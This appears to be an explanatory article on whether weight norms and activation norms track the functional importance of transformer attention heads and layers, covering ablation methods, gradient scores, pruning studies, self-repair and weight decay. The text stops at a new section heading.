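# Do weight magnitude and activation norms measure the importance of attention heads and layers?

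## What do heads and layers do, and what does it mean for one to be important?

Most large language models are transformers, which are neural networks that take in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign a probability to each possible next token. A transformer consists of a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the information at each position separately.

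People who study or compress these models often rank heads and layers by size. They measure the magnitude of each part's weights (the numbers fixed by training) or the length of the vectors it produces while the model runs. Such a ranking takes little compute, but it is harder to tell whether it matches a ranking by how much each part affects the model's predictions. Stating that question precisely requires some knowledge of how heads and layers work.

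### One token through the network

Many studies in this field use GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. It has 117 million parameters, 12 layers, 12 heads in each layer, and a vector of 768 numbers for each token (*Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, 2026). *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses a common test prompt for the model, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". GPT-2 small continues with "John", which it predicts at the position of the last token, "to".

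The model begins by looking up the vector for "to" in a table and adding a vector that encodes the position. This sum is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every head and layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all layers exchange information through it. Each layer makes two additions to it. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, write them as

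$$\tilde{r} = r + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}_1(r)), \qquad r_{\text{next}} = \tilde{r} + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}_2(\tilde{r})),$$

where $r$ is the stream as it enters the layer, Attn is the combined output of the heads, MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the feed-forward network, and LN is a normalisation step.

Normalisation rescales the stream before a block receives it. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm, which leaves out the subtraction. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, note that LayerNorm brings every vector to the same length, $\sqrt{d}$ for a stream of $d$ dimensions, before the learned scale and offset apply. This affects any ranking by size, because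 doubling the length of the whole stream would leave the next block's input unchanged. The size of a component's output therefore matters relative to the stream's length, and adding a vector of length 10 changes a short stream more than a long one.

An attention head works in three steps. It multiplies the (normalised) vector at the current position by a query matrix $W_Q$, and the vectors at this and all earlier positions by a key matrix $W_K$. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by the square root of the head's internal dimension, gives a score for each position. A softmax function then turns the scores into positive attention weights that sum to one. If only two tokens were in view, "John" with a score of 2 and "store" with a score of 0, the weights would be about 0.88 and 0.12. Finally the head multiplies each position's vector by a value matrix $W_V$, averages the resulting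 value vectors with the attention weights, and multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, which returns it to the width of the stream. With $x_j$ for the normalised vector at position $j$, written as a row, the output at position $i$ is

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O, \qquad a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i W_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right).$$

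The four matrices enter this formula only in pairs. The product $W_Q W_K^{\top}$ is the QK circuit, which sets how strongly one position attends to another. The product $W_V W_O$ is the OV circuit, which sets what the head adds to the stream once it attends to a position. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head takes information from is separable from what it copies from there. In GPT-2 small each head works in 64 dimensions (768 divided by 12), so both products are 768-by-768 matrices of rank at most 64. A head can attend heavily to a token and still add very little, because the value vector there may be short. Ferrando and colleagues point out that attention weights alone therefore don't account for the size of the vectors they multiply.

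The heads in a layer run in parallel. Implementations usually concatenate their results and apply one large output matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to running each head separately and adding the outputs. An experimenter can therefore remove one head without changing the outputs of the others in its layer.

The MLP then acts on each position separately. It multiplies the normalised stream $x$ by a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, passes every entry of the result through a nonlinear function $g$, and multiplies by a second matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, which gives $g(xW_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}}$. Each entry of $g(xW_{\text{in}})$ is the activation of one neuron, and the MLP's output is the sum of the rows of $W_{\text{out}}$, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, which makes 3,072 per layer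 in GPT-2 small.

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because every component adds its output to the stream, the logit of "John" is a sum of direct contributions from the starting vector, the 144 heads and the 12 MLPs, provided the scale of the final normalisation is held fixed. This sum leaves out indirect effects. A head in layer 3 also changes the input to every later component, which may matter more than its direct contribution to the logit.

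### The length of a vector and the size of a matrix

The L2 norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For $(3, 4)$ it is $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$. The Frobenius norm is the same calculation applied to all the entries of a matrix. A two-by-two matrix in which every entry is 2 has Frobenius norm $\sqrt{4+4+4+4} = 4$.

The same matrix shows how weight magnitude and activation norm differ. Multiplying it by the vector $(1, 1)$ gives $(4, 4)$, which has length about 5.7, but multiplying it by $(1, -1)$, a vector of the same length, gives $(0, 0)$. The output's length can be at most the input's length times the matrix's Frobenius norm, and how close it comes to that limit depends on the input's direction. Weight magnitude is therefore fixed once a model is trained, while an activation norm depends on the input, or on the collection of inputs it is averaged over.

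### Who ranks components by size

Engineers measure importance to decide which parts to remove when making a model smaller. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a typical case. NVIDIA wanted to run a 12-billion-parameter model on a graphics card with 22 GiB of memory, but the weights alone took up 22.9 GiB. The report calls scoring by gradients (how sensitively the loss responds to each part) impractical for models of this size, so the team used only forward passes (ordinary runs of the model). It scored neurons by the size of their activations on 1,024 text samples. To choose which layers to remove, it temporarily took out each one in turn, measured how much the logits changed, permanently removed the layer with the least effect, and repeated the process. The model had 62 layers, few enough to test one at a time, whereas a single feed-forward block had 20,480 neurons.

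The neuron scores came from Minitron, an earlier NVIDIA method that also covers attention heads. According to *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which describes the compression of a Polish language model, components whose activations stay small across the samples are the least critical and the first candidates for removal. Other pruning methods use only the weights and do not run the model. *Mechanistic Failure Modes* scores each head by the L2 norm of its query weights, and *Magnitude Profile Pruning* (2026) uses the norms of weight rows. *PALS* (2026) describes removing the smallest individual weights as the oldest and simplest approach to pruning, and one that ignores activations. Wanda, a method from 2024, uses both weights and activations. It multiplies the absolute value of each weight by the L2 norm of the input that the weight acts on, computed across all tokens of the sample text.

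Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a model computes its answers, have a different reason, which is to narrow a search. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines five models with between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks each, and testing every one by intervention takes a separate forward pass per component. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for locating behaviour inside language models, therefore lists "magnitude analysis" as a basic heuristic. Its premise is that "internal elements with larger numerical values often exert greater influence on the model's computation". The procedure scores each object, for example by its L2 norm or its largest entry, and keeps the objects above a threshold or the top few.

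The survey applies the idea to three kinds of quantity:

- weights, where unusually large rows can dominate the products they enter;
- activations and attention weights, where researchers have, for instance, picked out neurons that respond more strongly to text in one style than in another;
- distances between layers, where a small difference between the stream before and after a layer suggests that the layer is redundant.

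The premise seems reasonable because each component adds its output to the stream. A component whose output is close to zero on every input can hardly affect anything, and if two vectors point the same way, the longer one shifts the stream further. Zhang and colleagues call the method a "first-pass" screen that should precede stricter tests. They caution that a later layer may cancel a large activation, and that a component may be inactive only because the chosen text didn't require it.

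### What "important" can mean

A head may be important in the sense that it is large, or that the model's predictions on certain inputs get worse without it. It may also be important to a researcher because it does an identifiable job, such as attending from each token to the one before. People easily confuse these senses, but a head can be important in one sense and not in another.

A head can have an identifiable job without being very necessary for a task. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ranks the 324 heads of Geneformer, a transformer for gene-expression data, by how well their attention recovers known regulatory links between genes. Removing 20 random heads made the model significantly worse at predicting the effects of genetic perturbations. Removing the "regulatory" heads hurt these predictions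 less, but it changed the model's logits 23 times as much as removing random heads did. How important these heads appear therefore depends on which output one measures.

Evidence from language models is mixed on whether important heads are interpretable. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) compares two results from 2019. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads individually and found that the most important head in a layer usually had no interpretable attention pattern. Voita and colleagues trained a model under a penalty on the number of heads, so that the remaining heads could adapt as others were removed. The heads left at the end tended to be interpretable. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that single neurons with a clear, selective response mattered more than other neurons in some experiments but not in others.

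Knowing that a component is necessary doesn't tell us what it does, either. For each of six tasks, Li and Subramani identified the heads and MLP blocks that seemed most responsible for it, then removed them. Accuracy usually fell further than when they removed a random set of the same size and make-up, but it fell about as far when they removed the set chosen for a different task. The difference averaged 0.7 percentage points under one method of choosing the components and 5.4 under another. Because the components were necessary for almost all the tasks, removing them showed little about how the model solves any one task.

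An important component can look unimportant, depending on the inputs used to test it. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing a unit that responds to beds greatly reduced an image classifier's accuracy on bed-related classes but barely changed its overall accuracy.

Functional importance therefore needs a definition that names its inputs and its measure. It is the change in a model's output or loss, on a stated set of inputs, when someone removes or alters the component. Li and Janson write it as

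$$\Delta(M, A) = P(M^{\setminus A}) - P(M),$$

where $M$ is the model, $M^{\setminus A}$ is the model with component $A$ disabled, and $P$ is the expected loss on the chosen inputs. They compute the loss against the full model's own predictions; a common alternative is to compute it against the correct answers. Guo and colleagues instead track the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. With measures that refer to the correct answer the change can also go the other way. In Geneformer, removing the five lowest-ranked heads made the predictions slightly better.

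### What to put in a component's place

Disabling a component is called ablation. A transformer has no null value for a component's output, so the experimenter must choose what to replace it with (*Through the Looking Glass*, 2026). Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a set of inputs, and resample ablation with its output on another input from the same set.

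Apart from the ways each can mislead, these operations measure different things. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and the variation around that average. Zero ablation deletes both, while mean ablation deletes only the variation. If a head adds the same long vector to the stream at every position of every text, its activation norm is large, and zero ablation may well disrupt the model because later layers developed with that vector always present. Mean ablation leaves this head's output unchanged, so the head's importance by that measure is exactly zero.

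## How is the importance of a head measured directly?

The most direct way to measure a head's importance is to remove it and see how the model's output changes. Two studies from 2019 did this systematically, mainly in translation models. These models have an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. The encoder's heads can attend to later words as well as earlier ones, and the decoder has extra heads that attend to the encoder's output. Both studies judged translations by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations.

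### Removing heads in 2019

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, tested an English-to-French model with 16 heads in each attention layer. They replaced the output of one head at a time with zeros and left all other weights unchanged. Of the 96 removals in the encoder, only 8 changed the BLEU score by a statistically significant amount, and 4 of those 8 raised it. The intact model scored 36.05, and the most harmful removal lowered the score by 0.53 points. They also tested BERT, an encoder-only language model, on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and most of its heads were dispensable too.

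In most layers, they could even remove every head except the best one. The main exception was the last layer of heads connecting the decoder to the encoder, where doing this lowered the score by more than 13 BLEU points. Across the whole network, they could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without noticeable harm. Performance fell sharply when they removed more.

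Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed a much larger share of heads in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*. Their English-to-Russian model lost only 0.15 BLEU when they pruned 38 of its 48 encoder heads. A version for film subtitles lost 0.25 BLEU when they pruned 44 of the 48.

They let training choose the heads. Each head's output passed through a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplied it, and the training objective became

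$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_h P(g_h \neq 0),$$

where $g_h$ is the gate of head $h$. The second term is the expected number of open gates. A plain count of open gates has no useful gradient, so the researchers made the gates random during training and let the model learn their probabilities. Nearly all gates ended up either fully open or fully closed, and a larger $\lambda$ left fewer heads. The decoder stayed frozen, which prevented the jobs of the pruned heads from moving there.

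The encoder kept learning, however, which makes the two studies hard to compare. Michel and colleagues tested which heads a trained model could lose without further training, while Voita and colleagues found how few heads an encoder needs once the remaining ones have had a chance to adapt. When few heads remained, some that had attended to neighbouring words also began to track grammatical relations, so the 38 pruned heads weren't necessarily unimportant in the original model.

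### A score from gradients

Removing heads one at a time takes a separate evaluation for each head, so Michel and colleagues ranked heads for pruning by a score that takes less computation. They derived it from a mask, a number $\xi$ that multiplies a head's output, where $\xi = 1$ leaves the head unchanged and $\xi = 0$ removes it. If the loss $\mathcal{L}$ changes quickly as $\xi$ moves away from 1, the model is sensitive to that head.

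The mask affects the loss only through the head's output $h_i$ at each position $i$, which becomes $\xi h_i$. The chain rule gives

$$\left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi}\right|_{\xi=1} = \sum_i h_i \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_i}, \qquad I = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\sum_i h_i \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_i}\right|.$$

The score $I$ is the absolute value of this derivative, averaged over texts $x$. Computing the scores of all heads takes one forward and one backward pass per text.

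For example, a head whose output at a single position is $(3, 4)$ has norm 5. If the gradient of the loss with respect to that output is $(0.4, -0.3)$, the head's score is $|3 \times 0.4 - 4 \times 0.3| = 0$. A second head with output $(0.5, 0)$, a tenth as long, and gradient $(2, 0)$ has a score of 1. The first head scores lower despite its larger norm because its output is at right angles to the gradient, the only direction in which a small change would affect the loss.

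Size hasn't dropped out of the calculation, though. For one position, the score on a text equals

$$\|h\| \, \left\|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h}\right\| \, |\cos\theta|,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between output and gradient. The activation norm is one of three factors. If all heads had gradients of the same length at the same angle, ranking them by norm would give the same order as ranking them by $I$. Norms mislead to the extent that the other two factors vary between heads.

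Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial. Without it, a head that lowers the loss by 0.5 on one text and raises it by 0.5 on another would score 0, even though the model's predictions depend on it for both texts.

The score is still an approximation, because a gradient describes the effect of a small change and removing a head is a large one. The first head in the example could still matter if the loss curves as $\xi$ falls towards 0. Even so, when Michel and colleagues removed heads in order of their individual effects on BLEU or accuracy, performance fell sooner than when they removed them in order of $I$. Noise is a likely reason, because most of those individual effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Averaging signed effects over the test set also lets positive and negative effects cancel, which the absolute value in $I$ prevents.

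### Masking heads in a current model

*Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (Sheth, Lin and colleagues, 2026) returns to direct removal. Its method, Causal Attribution Pruning (CAP), sets one head's output to zero, runs the model on a few hundred reasoning problems, and records how much the loss on the correct solutions rises. Removing a head sometimes causes a huge loss on a handful of problems. To keep those problems from dominating the average, CAP splits the set into three or five subsets, scores the head on each, and takes the median. The ranking of heads was less stable with a single subset.

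In Llama-3-8B, a few heads had very large effects, mostly in layers 11 to 14 and in the first and last few layers. Most heads in layers 15 to 27 had almost no effect. The scores were more evenly spread in Mistral-7B. In each model, fewer than a fifth of the heads scored high.

CAP removes individual weights rather than whole heads. It converts each head's score into a factor between 1 and 10, multiplies the absolute value of every weight in the head by that factor, and removes the weights with the smallest products. For feed-forward weights, it uses the average factor of the heads in the same layer. Sheth and colleagues compared CAP with Wanda, which combines weight magnitude with activation norms. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics (GSM8K), questions that need several steps of everyday reasoning (StrategyQA) and science questions (ARC-Challenge).

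| Model | Weights removed | GSM8K, Wanda / CAP | StrategyQA, Wanda / CAP | ARC-Challenge, Wanda / CAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | none | 79.5 | 69.5 | 81.1 |
| | 10% | 59.5 / 71.5 | 65.0 / 65.5 | 68.7 / 74.2 |
| | 20% | 72.1 / 65.4 | 60.5 / 63.1 | 43.9 / 70.8 |
| Mistral-7B | none | 42.9 | 64.3 | 55.2 |
| | 10% | 46.4 / 45.7 | 65.1 / 65.3 | 34.0 / 34.2 |
| | 20% | 43.6 / 44.4 | 63.8 / 64.8 | 34.9 / 33.4 |

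CAP did better in 9 of the 12 comparisons, but several margins are below one percentage point. The figures are also noisy. Llama-3 pruned with Wanda scored far higher at mathematics with 20% of its weights removed than with 10%, which can hardly be a real benefit of pruning. CAP was slightly worse than Wanda at predicting ordinary text in all four settings, and at 50% sparsity the Llama-3 model it pruned collapsed. Sheth and colleagues attribute the collapse to the crude treatment of the feed-forward layers.

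This is modest evidence that measured importance adds information beyond weight magnitude, but it doesn't show that magnitude is useless, since CAP still uses it to choose among the weights within each head.

### What replaces the head

Michel and colleagues and Sheth and colleagues all used zero ablation, but the measured damage depends on the replacement.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared zero, mean and resample ablation on the individual numbers in a head's output before the output matrix acts on it. Most of these numbers vary symmetrically around zero, so their mean is close to zero. A minority have a different usual value, and some have two usual values, in which case the mean may be a value the number rarely takes. The researchers therefore added "peak" ablation, which sets each number to its most frequent value.

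They reasoned that ablation does two kinds of damage. It deletes the information that a component carries, and it may also push the stream into a state that later layers never received in training. Only the first kind reflects the component's importance, so a good replacement keeps the second kind small.

Mistral-7B normally predicts the next token correctly 60% of the time. Ablating a random half of the numbers in the model reduced its accuracy to 51.3% when they were replaced with peak values, 49.7% with means and 48.0% with zeros. Replacing them with values taken from random characters, random tokens or machine-written text reduced it to between 18% and 27%. An image model showed no significant difference between peak, mean and zero. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, zeros did more damage than peak values at 50% ablation but less at 90%.

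No replacement was best everywhere. The experiment by Pochinkov and colleagues shows that losses measured with different replacements aren't comparable. It doesn't show whether the ranking of whole heads would change with the replacement, because they chose the numbers at random and removed many of them together.

### Later components compensate

Ablation can also underestimate a head's importance because the rest of the model can compensate for its absence. Kevin Wang and colleagues first described this in GPT-2 small in 2022. They studied indirect object identification (IOI), such as completing the prompt about Mary, John and the apple with "John". They traced the circuit for this task, meaning the set of heads that together produce the answer. In the circuit's last step, name-mover heads attend from the final "to" back to "John" and copy the name to the output. When the researchers ablated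 these heads, other heads they called backup name movers, which normally contribute little, took over the copying.

Self-repair is the general term for later components compensating when an earlier one is ablated. To detect it, researchers compare the component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is the component's own contribution to the logit of the answer. The total effect is the change in that logit when the component is ablated and all later components have responded. Without self-repair, the total effect should usually be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablating a component also deprives later components of input.

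McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the opposite in most layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model. On 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport an athlete played, they ablated whole attention layers by replacing each layer's output with its output on other prompts. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more to the same answer. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

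The second mechanism was in the late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer. They lowered it less when an ablation had already reduced it. In the middle layers, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, because their model repaired itself despite being trained without dropout.

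Their toy model illustrates the two mechanisms. Let the output be $y = x + f$, where $x$ is an early component that normally equals $u$, and $f$ is a later one. Under self-repair, $f$ is 0 while $x$ is present and becomes $u$ when $x$ is missing, so $y$ is $u$ in both cases. Under erasure, $f$ always equals $-x$, so $y$ is always 0. Ablating $x$ doesn't change the output under either mechanism, even though $x$ normally supplies the whole output under self-repair and is always cancelled under erasure.

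In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single heads instead of whole layers, and used a million tokens of ordinary training text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to that logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several models. The amount varied a great deal from token to token, and sometimes the model overcompensated, so that ablating the head raised the correct token's logit. A few heads had sizeable direct effects that were not clearly related to the effect of ablating them.

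Part of the repair needs no backup head at all. The final normalisation divides the stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Ablating a head often shortens the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains in the stream counts for more. For a head in the last layer with only this normalisation after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

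where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$ instead of $-0.5$. A two per cent change in the length of the stream has hidden more than a third of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair.

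The results here also depend on what replaces the head's output. In one head of a small model, on the tokens where the head contributed most, the residual stream shrank in every case under zero ablation and in about 91% of cases under resample ablation. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing positively to that logit.

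Something similar to erasure also happens without any intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the stream in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between the two additions was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite in direction. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed to match. Ablating an output in such a model therefore also removes the correction to it, which reduces the measured effect. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern, so results from GPT-2 may not carry over to newer models in this respect.

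Whether a head with a backup counts as important depends on why someone is measuring it. The small total effect is the right measure for someone who wants to delete the head. But for someone who wants to know how the intact model produces "John", the name movers matter even if other heads could replace them. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that a component is unimportant because ablating it has little effect. The same caution applies when ablation is used to judge norms. A head with a large norm and a small measured effect may do nothing useful, or it may do useful work that other heads can take over.

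### Scores for single heads don't add up

Because of backups, removing two heads can also have a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. If either of two heads can supply "John", the model still gets the answer when one is removed but loses it when both are. The joint effect can also be smaller than the sum. When one head cancels the output of another, removing either one alone may do harm while removing both does none.

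The 2019 results contain examples of the first kind. Michel and colleagues could remove almost any single encoder head from their translation model without harming it, but they could remove only about a fifth of the model's heads at once. Most layers could be reduced to one head if the other layers were left intact, but the model could not work with only one head in every layer. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites more recent work with learned gates on heads, which also suggests that a head's effect depends on context and on the other heads.

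*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) offers one theoretical reason for such redundancy. It models a single attention layer that has to detect a signal varying along several hidden features. Each feature needs roughly one head, and the remaining heads can be pruned without much loss, so a layer with ten heads and four features could lose about six. Whether a particular head is expendable therefore depends on which others remain.

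One remedy is to score the heads again after every removal, as Guo and Sheridan (2026) do in *Greedy-Gnorm*. For each head, they compute the gradients of the model's output with respect to its query, key and value weights, take the norm of each gradient, average each norm over texts, and multiply the three averages. They remove the head with the smallest product, recompute all the scores, and repeat. Deleting a single head of BERT visibly changed the gradients in other layers, which supports their claim that earlier scores become outdated after a removal.

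BERT's accuracy at classifying the sentiment of financial texts fell from 96.82% to 90.08% when about a fifth of its heads were left. The method beat random removal in most settings, and also beat a ranking by attention entropy, which treats heads with widely spread attention as expendable. Removing the highest-scoring heads first made accuracy collapse quickly, so the scores carry information about importance.

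It's less clear how much the recomputation contributes. Guo and Sheridan calculated the entropy ranking only once, so their comparison changes both the kind of score and the number of times they compute it. Testing their own score without updates would have separated the two effects. The updates also require a round of backward passes for every head removed, and they still evaluate heads one at a time. If two heads can each compensate for the loss of the other, both may seem unimportant until one is removed.

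### How much a head matters and what it does

All these scores also depend on the data. Michel and colleagues repeated their single-head removals on text from a different domain, and the two sets of effects had a correlation above 0.5. The heads with the largest effects tended to be the same in both domains, but the agreement was far from complete. When Sheth and colleagues calibrated CAP on encyclopedia text instead of reasoning problems, the pruned models tended to do worse at mathematics and science.

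Even on fixed data, a score measures how much the output depends on a head but doesn't show what the head does, so Voita and colleagues had to establish that separately. They first scored the heads by layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the logit of the predicted word and works backwards, dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. A few heads in each layer scored far higher than the rest. The researchers then examined where these heads attended. Some attended to the previous or next word at least 90% of the time. Others followed grammatical relations. One head in an English-to-Russian model linked verbs to their objects with 78% accuracy, compared with 41% for a guess based on the most common distance between the two.

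In every trained model, one head in the first layer scored much higher than the others. This head attends to the rarest words in a sentence. In the subtitle model, it picked the rarest word in 66% of the sentences that contained an uncommon one. Its relevance score alone did not distinguish it from a head that tracks verbs. The attention pattern shows where the head attends, but not what it copies from a rare word into the residual stream.

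## Do larger weights mark the more important heads?

Ranking heads by weight norm takes the least compute of any method, because it requires no text and no forward pass. But many different sets of weights implement exactly the same head, so the ranking may depend on an arbitrary choice among them.

### One head, many norms

Multiplying every entry of a head's value matrix by 10 and dividing every entry of its output matrix by 10 leaves the head's output unchanged on every input, because the two matrices affect the output only through their product. If both matrices had norm 2 before, they now have norms 20 and 0.2. The head moves up in a ranking by value-matrix norm and down in a ranking by output-matrix norm. A score that adds the two squared norms rises from 8 to about 400.

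The same thing happens with any invertible matrix $A$ placed between the value and output matrices, and with any invertible $B$ placed between the query and key matrices:

$$(W_V A)(A^{-1} W_O) = W_V W_O, \qquad (W_Q B)(W_K B^{-\top})^{\top} = W_Q W_K^{\top}.$$

In GPT-2 small, $A$ and $B$ are 64-by-64 matrices, which leaves 4,096 free numbers in each. (GPT-2 also adds biases to its queries, keys and values, and these have to change along with the matrices.)

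Many newer models, including Llama, have less of this freedom because they encode position with rotary embeddings. These rotate pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. $B$ must preserve the effect of these rotations, so it can rescale or rotate each pair but can't mix different pairs. For example, multiplying all queries by 10 and dividing all keys by 10 still leaves the attention scores unchanged. The value and output matrices keep their full freedom, because rotary embeddings don't act on them.

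In models with grouped-query attention, such as Llama 3, several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. Multiplying a shared value matrix by 10 requires dividing the output matrix of every head in the group by 10 to compensate. This preserves the ratios between the norms of the output matrices within the group but changes their ratios to the norms in other groups. A more general $A$ can change even the ratios within a group if the group's heads use different internal dimensions.

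### What the norm of the product leaves out

Taking the norm of the OV product $W_V W_O$ removes the ambiguity, since the product is the same for every choice of $A$. The norm still takes no account of the inputs that the head receives. Compare two OV matrices,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad N = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$M$ has a Frobenius norm of about 10, roughly seven times that of $N$, which is about 1.4. But if the inputs lie only along the second axis, $M$ produces outputs a tenth as long as those of $N$. For example, $M$ maps $(0, 1)$ to $(0, 0.1)$, while $N$ leaves it unchanged.

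For inputs in general, the average squared length of the output is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|xM\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}(M^{\top} C M), \qquad C = \mathbb{E}[x^{\top}x],$$

where $C$ records how far the inputs extend in each direction. If they extend equally in all directions, $C$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the average is proportional to $\|M\|_F^2$. The Frobenius norm is then exactly the right measure of output size at a single position. Large language models are far from this case. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, cite earlier work showing that, in models above roughly 6 billion parameters, a few dimensions of the hidden state hold values about 100 times larger than the typical one.

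A small OV norm is more informative than a large one. The norm limits the length of a head's output, so a head whose OV norm is close to zero can add almost nothing to the residual stream, but a head with a large norm may still add little.

The norm of the QK product is even harder to interpret as importance, because the QK circuit writes nothing to the residual stream. Scaling up the product makes attention sharper, and a fivefold increase can put nearly all of the attention on one token. A head that averages evenly over many tokens needs only small scores, but its average may still be useful. Part of the product may also have no effect, because adding the same amount to every position's score leaves the attention weights unchanged.

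### How weight decay balances the matrices

The rescaling argument shows that norms could be arbitrary, but training may still settle on particular ones. Most language models are trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the simplest case this is equivalent to adding a penalty to the loss, $\frac{\lambda}{2}$ times the sum of all squared weights. The penalty distinguishes between versions of a head that compute the same function. Scaling the value matrix by $c$ and the output matrix by $1/c$ changes their part of the penalty to

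$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(c^2\|W_V\|_F^2 + \frac{1}{c^2}\|W_O\|_F^2\right),$$

which is smallest when the two norms are equal. A head with norms of 20 and 0.2 therefore drifts back towards 2 and 2.

Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, prove the stronger result that wherever training on the penalised loss converges, the matrices satisfy $W_V^{\top}W_V = W_O W_O^{\top}$. The squared norm of each matrix then equals the sum of the singular values of their product (the factors by which the product stretches or shrinks its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions). The product determines both matrices up to a rotation of the head's internal dimensions, which doesn't change any norm. The same holds for queries and keys.

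The matrices approach this balance exponentially fast, and stronger weight decay gets them there sooner. The proof covers idealised gradient descent. For AdamW, a more complicated optimiser common in language-model training, Kobayashi and colleagues show a similar result under simplifying assumptions and confirm it in small experiments. In the trained weights of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, they found that the query and key norms mostly matched, as did the value and output norms. With grouped-query attention, by the same reasoning, a shared value matrix would balance against all the output matrices in its group combined. If four heads share a value matrix and their output matrices have equal norms, its norm should be twice that of each output matrix.

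Weight decay is also an argument for norms. It penalizes large weights, so a head should keep them only where they reduce the loss. Kobayashi and colleagues work this out for a network of two linear layers that learns a set of independent patterns. A pattern of strength $s$ ends up with a weight of $s - \lambda$ in the product of the two layers, or zero if $s$ is below $\lambda$, so the size of a weight in this network does measure how useful it is. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a pattern of strength 1 keeps a weight of 0.6 and one of strength 0.3 disappears.

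The calculation assumes that inputs vary equally in all directions, as does using the Frobenius norm to measure average output size. Weight decay also seems too weak at ordinary settings to remove many patterns. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that attention products stay close to full rank at the usual decay strength of 0.1, so they still use nearly all their available dimensions. A strength of 1.0 roughly halves the rank of the QK product. Weight decay therefore largely resolves the objection that norms are arbitrary, but norms still lack information about the inputs.

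### From Optimal Brain Damage to Wanda

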